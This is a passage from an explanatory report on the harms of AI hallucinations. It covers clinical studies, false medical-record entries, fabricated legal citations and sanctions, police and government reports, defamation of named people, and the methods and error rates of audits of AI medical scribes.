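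The gains were modest, and assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. Those who consulted the chatbot sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out its appropriate recommendations. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the chatbot's replies to them. The study did not plant false advice, so it can't show how often physicians would have accepted it.

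### Invented facts and missing facts

If most potential harm comes from what a model leaves out, invented facts might be a minor problem in clinical reasoning. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three stages. The models had to ask for test results one at a time before committing to a diagnosis and a treatment plan, as a doctor has to.

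Braitsch and colleagues then looked for errors in the written reasoning of the 17 models that displayed it in full. They found at least one error in 89 of 1,008 pieces of reasoning, or 8.8%. Ten errors were of high severity, but none was critical, which would have meant that it could directly harm a patient. Invented information was rare. The models mostly kept to the results they were given, which is evidence against the idea that models constantly make up clinical facts.

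This is only partly reassuring, because the error count deliberately left out incomplete workups, missed key findings and wrong diagnoses, which other parts of the study measured. Those are the errors one would expect to hurt patients. The researchers also used a model, Claude Opus 4.6, to count the errors, and checked a random sample of 50 pieces of reasoning.

The results were much worse on the measures that did include such errors. The best model reached 68% overall accuracy, and the average was 56%. The models asked for about 57% of the available information in the first two stages but only 26% in the last, often leaving genetic results unread. Many identified the right disease but not the subtype, which in blood cancer can determine the treatment. Their explanations still scored well for quality, so a doctor reading one would have had little reason to suspect that a decisive test was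 missing.

The two studies are fairly consistent with each other. A model given reliable facts seldom needs to invent any, but it may stop searching too soon or leave out part of the plan. Inventions were rare in the blood-cancer cases, but they may not be rare with AI scribes, which may have to work from a conversation that lacks some of the facts.

### False entries in the record

A false entry can hurt a patient long after the conversation that produced it, through someone who never saw the AI. In the example of the telephone note, the invented examination of a rash changes the decision of a second doctor who reads the note later, not that of the clinician who signed it. An investigator who asked what AI the second doctor had used would learn that the doctor had used none.

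Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, describes the problem as blurring the distinction between what was observed, inferred and verified. Someone who reads such an entry later often cannot check it. The rash may have changed since, and if nobody kept the recording, only the patient or the first clinician could say that no examination took place.

The kind of fact determines whether a later step catches the error. A doctor about to give aspirin can ask the patient about an allergy, provided the patient is conscious and knows the answer. But if the record already lists the allergy, the doctor may see no reason to ask. An invented normal finding is harder to catch, because a doctor who reads that a patient's abdomen is normal tends not to order a test to confirm it.

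False entries can also lead to harm by the other routes. In an electronic consultation of the kind that Wu and colleagues used, the specialist relies on the record alone, without meeting the patient. If the record contains an invented finding, the specialist may reason soundly and still give wrong advice, as may any model that reads the same record. A benchmark would not count this advice as an error, because its scoring assumes the facts of the case are correct.

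Published cases that trace such an entry to an injury are hard to find. These injuries could be rare, or they could equally be going unrecognized, since the second doctor in the example would probably record a late diagnosis rather than a false note. To find out, a hospital would have to work backwards from late diagnoses and drug errors, comparing the notes with any surviving recordings.

### Potential harm is not a count of injured patients

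Wu and colleagues warn against estimating the number of people harmed by multiplying their benchmark's error rates by the number of people who use AI. Those rates describe a selected set of cases, not how often such errors happen in clinics. OpenAI has said that 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, so even a small percentage would give an enormous but unsupported number of victims.

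An example with invented numbers shows how much the number of errors can differ from the number of injuries. Suppose that doctors consult a model about 1,000 patients and that 50 of the answers contain a potentially severe error. In 20 cases the doctor notices the error or does the right thing anyway. A pharmacist, a specialist or a follow-up visit corrects 20 of the remaining 30 in time. Of the last ten patients, one is injured, because the dangerous possibility was real only for that patient. A study like NOHARM measures the 50 errors. The number of injured patients could be none, one or ten, and the other steps would need to be measured separately.

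Estimates of potential harm may also understate the danger. Wu and colleagues added missing details to the cases, which may have helped the models, and real questions are often vaguer. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment that gave ChatGPT the sort of incomplete description a patient might type. Experts and non-experts both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 responses. The review notes, however, that the experiment did not measure whether anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* similarly found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on what people said they would do, not on what they did.

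The total number of injuries would still not show whether AI makes patients worse off, since patients are also harmed without it. The 37% for doing nothing is not a fair baseline, because a doctor without AI would still act. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar patients to care with or without the AI and track their outcomes, including late diagnoses, emergency admissions and deaths. It would have to count both the harm the AI caused and the harm it prevented, as in the heart attack case. The people judging the outcomes should not know which group a patient was in.

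The right comparison also differs by route. Without a chatbot, a patient at home may search the web, call a nurse or wait to see what happens, and only sometimes consult a doctor. The alternative to an AI scribe is a note that a tired clinician types from memory, which will also have errors. Few patients are choosing between a chatbot and a specialist, so a trial that compared the two would be relevant to few of them.

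Such a trial would have to be large, because severe injuries are uncommon. If 1% of patients suffered one under ordinary care and AI reduced this to 0.8%, a trial would need roughly 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a similar increase would take about as many. The randomized part of NOHARM has the right basic design, but it compared 606 written plans, none of which was used to treat a patient.

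## Tracing harm in courts, public decisions and reputations

A false statement is easier to trace through a court case than through a hospital. Court files preserve the documents, the opposing side has good reason to look for mistakes, and judges usually explain their decisions in writing. The resulting records are a good source on errors that someone noticed, but are of little use for studying undetected ones.

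### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that involve hallucinated material. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a decision qualifies if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations.

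Not every case on the list led to a penalty. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October, when it had 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 US cases, 587 involved lawyers, and only 116 of those were flagged for a professional sanction. Other entries record a warning or an order to explain what happened.

The list includes only errors that someone caught, so it can't show how many were missed. If the opponent and the judge both believe a false citation, it never appears on the list.

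Trends in the list are also hard to interpret. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 by the end of December. But recent counts tend to grow as cases are added late. Of the 150 cases added between 10 October and 23 November, at least 33 must belong to earlier quarters, because the fourth quarter had only 117. The decline still looks too large for late additions to explain fully.

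Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Lawyers have not stopped using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the count would also fall if misgrounding, which is harder to spot, had replaced fabrication.

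Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". A list of caught errors is weak evidence for this, though he may be right. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scientific publishing systematically, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Courts probably catch a larger share because, unlike scientific papers, court filings face an opponent with a reason to attack their citations. To find out how much larger, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings.

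### Who files false citations

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases from Charlotin's list in which the filing came from a lawyer's office. The court orders date from June 2023 to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved a version of ChatGPT. Some involved products sold specifically to lawyers.

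Small practices dominate the US legal profession, and the analysis has no figures for how many briefs each kind of firm filed, so it cannot show whether a brief from a small firm is more likely to contain a false citation. Still, Pfefferkorn's explanation is plausible: lawyers in small offices have heavy caseloads and little support, so they have more to gain from a tool that saves time and fewer colleagues to check its work. Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days.

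People who represent themselves make up an even larger group, with 885 of the US entries in October 2026, about three in five. The pattern is similar in the United Kingdom, where the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) attributed 64% of the entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to self-represented litigants and 18% to lawyers. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the percentages do not establish which group makes errors more often. Self-represented litigants would still be vulnerable, because many use a chatbot when they can't afford a lawyer, so nobody with legal training reads the result before the court does.

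### A nonexistent precedent in a decision to prosecute

In England, a false citation entered the official record of a decision to prosecute a child. Police arrested the boy in April 2024 over an offense he allegedly committed when he was 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, decided in October 2025 to charge him, and his solicitors asked for a review. On 21 April 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution. The written record of that decision cited a 2024 case called *R v J* three times.

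The chief Crown prosecutor, a more senior official, confirmed the decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), which summarizes the High Court's judgment, reports that the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October. The boy's lawyers then discovered that *R v J* does not exist, an error that had gone undetected for more than five months.

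The prosecutor said the citation should have been to *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that that case did not contain the legal propositions in the record either. If they were right, correcting the name would have replaced a fabricated citation with a misgrounded one, which cites a real case that does not support the claim.

The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled on 29 October that it made no difference to the boy's challenge, which they dismissed. According to Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, they decided the challenge on whether any principle in the record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others. The prosecutor's decision was therefore lawful without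 the false citation. The court did not need to establish whether the prosecutor would have made the same decision without it.

The link to AI is also less certain than the headlines suggest, because the judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI summary that appeared during an internet search, while the CPS said only that the error came from researching the law on the internet. If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may never have decided to use AI. The CPS has a strict policy that bars AI from legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy, but prosecutors can easily break such a policy by accident when an ordinary search engine puts a generated answer above its results.

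### A corrected brief with more false citations

A case in Nevada shows why a false citation may be hard to fix even after an opponent has pointed it out. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, quotes at length from an order by Judge Andrew Gordon that became public in June 2026. A plaintiff known as JD2 was suing several Nevada brothels, represented by a local lawyer and lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group. After the judge dismissed her claims, her lawyers asked him to reconsider.

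The local lawyer had used AI, and the motion cited nonexistent sources, included quotations that did not appear in the sources, and relied on cases that did not support the argument. Bistro, one of the defendants, listed these errors in its response, but JD2's lawyers did not withdraw the motion. Their reply contained more misquotations, which Bistro also pointed out. About a month later, JD2's lawyers filed amended versions of both documents, but the amended motion still cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and cited a real one, *Marcum*, for a proposition it does not address.

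Those two citations supported a central part of the argument, that a contract obtained through a threat is void under Nevada law. A void contract never had any effect, whereas a voidable one stands until the threatened person cancels it. JD2's new local lawyer later admitted to the judge that he could find no existing Nevada law to support the argument. A correction can fail partly because, when a model has invented the authority for a claim, there may be no real authority to replace it, in which case the honest correction is to drop the claim.

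Six NCOSE attorneys were on the case, and lawyers from both sides of the partnership agreed that NCOSE was supposed to double-check the local lawyer's citations in the motion. But the NCOSE attorneys had not even read Bistro's response, which identified the errors.

Other lawyers have made corrections that were mostly cosmetic. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist, then submitted a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the same inaccurate account of the cases. The cases were real, so the error was misgrounding. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

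### Who bears the cost

A court may fine a lawyer who files a false citation, but much of the harm falls on other people. Clients depend on briefs they did not write and usually can't assess. In the Nevada case, the judge struck the defective filings and refused to reconsider the dismissal. JD2 might well have lost anyway, because no Nevada law supported the argument, but she never got a properly prepared motion.

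When a brief cites cases that don't exist, the other side has to pay someone to look for them. Barago (2026) argues in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* that lawyers can no longer assume the other side's authorities are real, so they must vet them too. A court can order reimbursement, as the Nevada judge did when he made NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm pay Bistro's reasonable legal fees. Someone who checks every citation in a brief and finds nothing wrong also spends money but has no such remedy.

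Self-represented litigants write their own filings, and their own cases are at stake. In one of the earliest entries on Charlotin's list, a court in Maine dismissed one such litigant's complaint in June 2023 and ordered them to pay the other side's fees and costs. The entry records two fabricated cases and a misrepresented exhibit.

False citations waste courts' time and can also end up in judgments. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge refused the wife's request to reopen the divorce. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, which relied on two nonexistent cases that the judge did not catch. The state's Court of Appeals vacated the order in 2025. The error came to light because the wife appealed, which many people in her position could not afford to do.

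### Sanctions and verification rules

The first widely known penalty came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. Two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

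Penalties have varied widely since then. According to Vaquill, the median amount for US lawyers is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204.38, though these figures combine fines with orders to pay the opponent's fees. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned two lawyers over nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and gross misrepresentations of real cases. The court ordered each to pay $2,500, barred both from practicing before it for six months, and required their firm to certify its filings for two years.

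Several courts have said that they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been candid. That gives lawyers a reason to confess once someone has challenged a citation, but a weaker reason to report an error that nobody else has noticed, because they face no penalty if it stays unnoticed. A lawyer in Colorado discovered fake citations before a hearing, did not alert the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days of the suspension.

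Some courts now require verification in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement is needed because a rule about existence alone would allow misgrounding. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule on AI and decided against it. US lawyers are already responsible for what they sign, whatever tool produced it, so a certificate is mainly a reminder. Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers will sign one without checking their citations.

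There is no good evidence that sanctions or rules reduce the problem. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October, despite the publicity around *Mata*. AI use was also growing quickly, so entries might have risen even faster without penalties. The decline within 2026 followed both many more sanctions and better models, and Charlotin attributes it mainly to the models.

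Sanctions do not always seem to make lawyers more careful. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces an order about a party's lawyers, whom the judge had already fined $3,000 each. They then attributed a principle to binding precedent that did not contain it and got the citation wrong. The judge wrote that the earlier sanctions appeared to have had "little, if any, remedial impact". But lawyers who offend again are probably more likely to be reported than those who become more careful, so such cases can't settle whether sanctions work either.

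Because courts adopt rules at different times, researchers could run a better test. They could check every citation in random samples of filings from before and after each change, and compare the results with filings from courts that changed nothing. Counting only the errors that were caught would not be enough, because a new rule might prompt judges and opposing lawyers to look harder, which would raise the number of known cases even if the number of false citations fell.

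### Police and government documents

Most public documents face less hostile scrutiny than court filings do. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match against Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had given the group an intelligence report that mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

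The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to apologize and explained that the mistake came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The match had been played two months earlier, so the correction came too late for the excluded supporters to attend.

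It is much less clear that the invented match caused the ban. A review by Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies in the police's case and concluded that confirmation bias had influenced it. If the police were looking for evidence to support a ban, they might have recommended one even without Copilot's error. The same bias would have made the error harder to catch, because people tend to check a claim less carefully when it supports what they already believe.

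Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who fail to meet their obligations. The department published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent publications, including a book attributed to a law professor he knew of. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and refunded part of its fee.

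The department maintained that the substance and recommendations had not changed. No one has shown that a welfare recipient lost money because of the false references, so the known harm is to public money and to trust in the review. But as with the CPS, if the conclusions stand without the references, it is unclear what purpose the references served. A reader who wanted to know whether the system treated people lawfully would reasonably have given weight to a judge's words.

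An AI-written document can also mislead about whose words it contains. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes an assault case in which a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim personal statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Such a statement is supposed to explain, in the victim's own words, how a crime affected them. The Court of Appeal condemned the officer's method but dismissed the offender's application to challenge a four-year sentence. There is no report that Copilot invented any facts, but a judge who didn't know how the statement was written could have taken its emphasis and emotion for the mother's own.

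### False statements about named people

Invented references are often false statements about real people. The fabricated opinions in *Mata* named real judges as their authors, and Yin found that hallucinated references disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent. A false accusation of a crime can do much more damage than credit for a nonexistent paper, which is seldom very harmful.

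In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because an AI summary in Google's search results had wrongly described him as a sex offender. The summary had apparently confused him with another man with the same surname. The organizers told MacIsaac why they had cancelled, and later apologized. If they had booked someone else without telling him the reason, he would probably never have known why he had lost the work.

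Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. He learned of this error only because he asked. The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which would have made the accusation more believable to anyone who knew him slightly. In March 2025 the privacy organization noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had violated the European requirement that personal data be accurate.

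Most people in Holmen's position would not find out. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot makes the accusation in a private conversation and may answer the next person differently. Suppose a model makes a false accusation in 1% of its answers about someone. If that person asks about themselves 20 times, they have an 82% chance of never seeing it. If employers, neighbors and others ask 1,000 times, about ten answers will contain it. Models are also likely to make such errors about private citizens, because the training data contain little about them.

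Correcting the statement is difficult because the model may not store it as a sentence that someone could edit. It generates the accusation from the same parameters it uses for everything else. The company can block answers that contain a particular name, but this also suppresses true information and affects other people who share the name. The company can also have the model search the web before answering. After OpenAI added web search, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model. A correction by one company also doesn't change other companies' models or reach people who have already read the accusation.

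The law may not help much either. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. One of the court's reasons was that the journalist had not believed the answer. He soon established that it was false and never published it. A reader who believed the answer could have harmed Walters, but would have had little reason to tell him about it.

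## Measuring how many errors the outputs contain

Charlotin's list of court cases grows only when someone notices a false citation. To measure how often a system makes errors, including the ones nobody notices, an auditor has to check every output in a sample. This involves choosing the sample, establishing what each output should have contained, deciding what counts as an error and how serious it is, verifying the findings, and reporting the error rate with its uncertainty.

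The August 2026 audit of three commercial AI scribes by Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%). The audit, which also uncovered the invented examinations in telephone notes, is a good example because the researchers published their whole method. They work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, but used none of its products in the audit.

### Choosing the outputs

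The best sample is a random draw from the outputs that people use. Users' ratings are a poor guide to where the errors are. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, had a model check 1,446 notes that clinicians had rated from 1 to 5 while using a scribe made by Suki AI, the researchers' employer. According to the model, even the top-rated notes left out about 21% of the facts discussed, and about 6% of their sentences had no support. The model's counts are rough, but they correlated only weakly with the ratings, so an auditor who looked only at low-rated notes would probably miss many errors.

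Fox and colleagues instead put the same 142 consultations through all three products: 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated US consultations, and 40 that they wrote themselves. This allowed them to compare the products on identical material, but the overall error rate depends on the mix of consultations. Verified errors appeared in 43.4% of notes from the UK recordings, compared with 13.5% of notes from ten consultations whose writer did not know which traps the other scripts contained.

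The products also contributed unequal numbers of notes. One wrote two notes per consultation and so supplied half of the total. It had the lowest rate, 21.3%, against 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two. Giving each product equal weight would raise the overall rate to 34.7%. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, partly because the one with the lowest rate received transcripts while the others worked from audio. A clinic that wants to know its own error rate would need to sample its own notes and record which consultations took place by telephone.

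### Building an answer key

The usual shortcut for deciding what a note should contain is to compare it with a reference note written by a clinician. Two public datasets, PriMock57 from the UK and ACI-Bench from the US, pair consultations with such notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 of these reference notes against the transcripts. Every note conflicted with its transcript on at least one point that could affect the patient's understanding or care, with an average of 10.7 such discrepancies per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. In one case, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

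These averages probably overstate the problem. A single model counted the discrepancies by a strict standard, and more than half of them were missing facts, some absent because PriMock57's notes are meant to be terse. But without the missing facts, the averages are still 4.8 and 3.0 discrepancies per note.

Clinicians who reviewed 40 of the ACI-Bench reference notes for Gupta and colleagues confirmed at least one hallucination in 32 of them and at least one improper omission in all 40. One note describes a tender left wrist in a patient who came in with pain in the right arm. The clinicians initially marked 44 sentences as hallucinated, but the number rose to 102 after someone reviewed every disagreement between them and a model. That reviewer could see the model's verdicts, so part of the increase may reflect deference to the model, but the clinicians probably also missed quite a few errors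 when working alone.

If a benchmark uses such notes as the correct answer, an AI scribe scores lower for avoiding the clinician's errors than for repeating them. Common measures of similarity also change little when a note contains a serious error. ROUGE-1, for example, scores a text from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with the reference. When Gupta and colleagues added an invented normal examination finding to each of the 40 notes, the average score fell by only 0.016.

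Faulty answer keys also occur outside clinical notes. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tests models on questions about hospital records. A physician who reviewed its reference answers rated 44% fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. These faults explained 63% of the cases where the automatic grader marked a good answer as bad. With a key this faulty, small differences between models' scores mean little, and a perfect score would suggest that a model had reproduced the key's errors.

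A better approach is to build the key from the source. For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues had a model read each transcript, without seeing any note, and list the facts that a complete note must contain, each with a supporting quotation. They then used other model calls to find items that were unsupported, trivial or based on outside information. They tested the method on 27 consultations that already had human-written lists, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts in those lists.

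It did much worse at first on real recordings. For 19 of the 57 UK consultations, the key still had serious faults after a round of revision, partly because the model had turned garbled speech into definite facts. The researchers added a rule that anything unclear in the transcript must stay unclear in the key. Otherwise, the key might contain the same invented allergy as the note it is supposed to check. With this rule and several other changes, they had to discard only four keys.

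### Deciding what counts and how much it matters

Many apparent errors are debatable. If a patient said that the pain started yesterday and the note gave a calendar date, Fox and colleagues counted the date as a hallucination, although a scribe in a real clinic would know the date of the consultation. They also counted invented names and sexes, which a patient's record might have supplied. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Without the invented dates and identities, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

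Auditors also have to decide whether a fact counts as missing if it appears in the wrong part of the note. Of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined, ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks only at the allergy list would not see an allergy mentioned under family history. Auditors should settle such rules before reading the notes and state which errors they did not look for. Fox and colleagues did not search specifically for wrong drug codes or stigmatizing language, so a buyer can learn almost nothing about either from their rate.

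Graders also need written rules for severity. When two versions of the same model graded the severity of 171 potential errors without such rules, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models from different companies that used a written rubric reached 0.66. The models and the items differed between the two tests, so the rubric may not explain all of the difference in agreement.

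Under the rubric, an error is "critical" if the next clinician would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. An error that only makes the note a worse record is "supporting", and one with no plausible consequence is "peripheral". Graders who are torn between two grades choose the lower one. Of the 617 graded findings in the audit, 476 were critical. The researchers had already filtered out most of the trivial errors, so this proportion of about three-quarters does not apply to scribe errors in general.

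### Finding and verifying the errors

Fox and colleagues searched for errors in two stages. In the first, called discovery, a model compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to keep.

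In the second stage, two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript for each candidate and were told to reject it if they could defend the note at all. Both models accepted 423 candidates and rejected 4,663. A third model settled the other 812, accepting 195. That left 618 verified findings, about one candidate in ten. Since several passes often found the same mistake, the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors. One note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen that the patient took for menstrual cramps. Another recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet booked it.

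Two clinicians then checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. The first, a physician and co-author, judged 20 of 21 accepted findings to be real errors. The second, who had no other involvement in the study, judged all 12 in a different set to be real. But both also saw candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors.

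The most obvious explanation is that the accepted findings are mostly real and that the models rejected many real errors along with the false ones. The two clinicians upheld 45 of the 46 items they saw, which could also mean that clinicians tend to agree with any error someone points out to them. Including candidates known to be false would help distinguish the two explanations.

Nobody knows how many errors the discovery stage missed. It may have missed omissions in particular, since models are poor at detecting what a note leaves out. One way to estimate the misses is to plant known errors and count how many the search finds. Gupta and colleagues planted eleven kinds of defect in reference notes, and their model judges found a median of 95% of each kind. But the judges for misplaced text found only 13% of the misplacements that clinicians had marked in real notes. Planted errors can evidently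 be much easier to find than natural ones, so the detection rate for planted errors may be higher than the rate in use.

The last step is to calculate an interval. Fox and colleagues drew 142 consultations at random from their original 142, allowing repeats, and recalculated the share of notes with an error. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 27.0% to 35.6%. They drew whole consultations instead of single notes because notes on the same consultation tend to share problems, such as an inaudible name. The interval accounts only for chance in which consultations were sampled. It doesn't account for errors missed during discovery, or for verdicts that might change if the same models were run again.

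A smaller audit is cheaper but much less precise. In a subsample of 115 notes, the error rate was 27.8%, with an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. An auditor would need roughly 290 independent notes from each of two products to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if one had errors in 20% of its notes and the other in 30%. Model calls for all 565 notes cost about $530, so a larger audit need not be prohibitively expensive.

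### How the review standard changes the rate

The audit's second main result is that a more lenient instruction raised the share of candidates the reviewer accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidates from the subsample of 115 notes again, with the same evidence and settings. Under the original, strict instruction, it had to reject a candidate when uncertain and excuse justified inferences, normal documentation habits and clinically trivial differences. Under the lenient one, it had to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if the error was minor or arguable.

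| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So the same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the instructions. Both figures are valid because they measure different things. A hospital that wants to know how often a note could endanger someone needs a fairly strict standard, though the clinicians' checks suggest that the one used here is too strict even for that. Something closer to the lenient standard is better for estimating how much editing doctors will have to do. The rate also depends on the model. With identical strict instructions, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

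The standard also affects which errors an audit finds. The strict panel accepted only 4.3% of the candidate errors that involved text in the wrong section, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. The standard also changes how products compare. The share of candidates accepted was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict standard, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one.

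Error rates in other studies also depend on what counts as an error and who checks for it. In a scribe vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, the share of output flagged as hallucinated fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences. In another vendor's study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies whose hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range must come from real differences between systems and tasks, but nobody can tell how much without knowing the standards each study used.

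NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but there is no agreed way to measure one, so a supplier that reports 5% may have a worse product than one that reports 30%. Buyers should at least ask for the instructions that the reviewers followed. Putting all the products through the same audit would be better.

That audit should ideally include notes written by clinicians, which Fox and colleagues' audit did not. They cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. The 31% therefore can't all be attributed to AI, since some of it reflects the standard used to count hallucinations and some reflects errors that people also make.

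### Errors per sentence and errors per note

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 1.47%, which matches the lowest rate in the review of 30 studies. Two doctors checked each of 450 notes sentence by sentence against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences.

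This sounds far better than errors in 31.3% of notes, but a note has many sentences. Here the average was about 29, so there were 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note. If these were scattered at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

Errors tend to cluster, so the true share was probably lower. In the 40 reference notes that Gupta and colleagues examined, hallucinations appeared in 5.4% of sentences and 80% of notes. If they had been scattered randomly, they would have appeared in about 93% of notes. The similarity between 35% and 31.3% is a coincidence, because Asgari and colleagues' figure covers only hallucinations, while Fox and colleagues also counted omissions and used a different standard.

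The choice of denominator can also distort comparisons within a study. Asgari and colleagues found 1,712 omissions, about nine times the number of hallucinations. But their omission rate, 3.45%, is only a little more than twice their hallucination rate, because it is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the much shorter notes.

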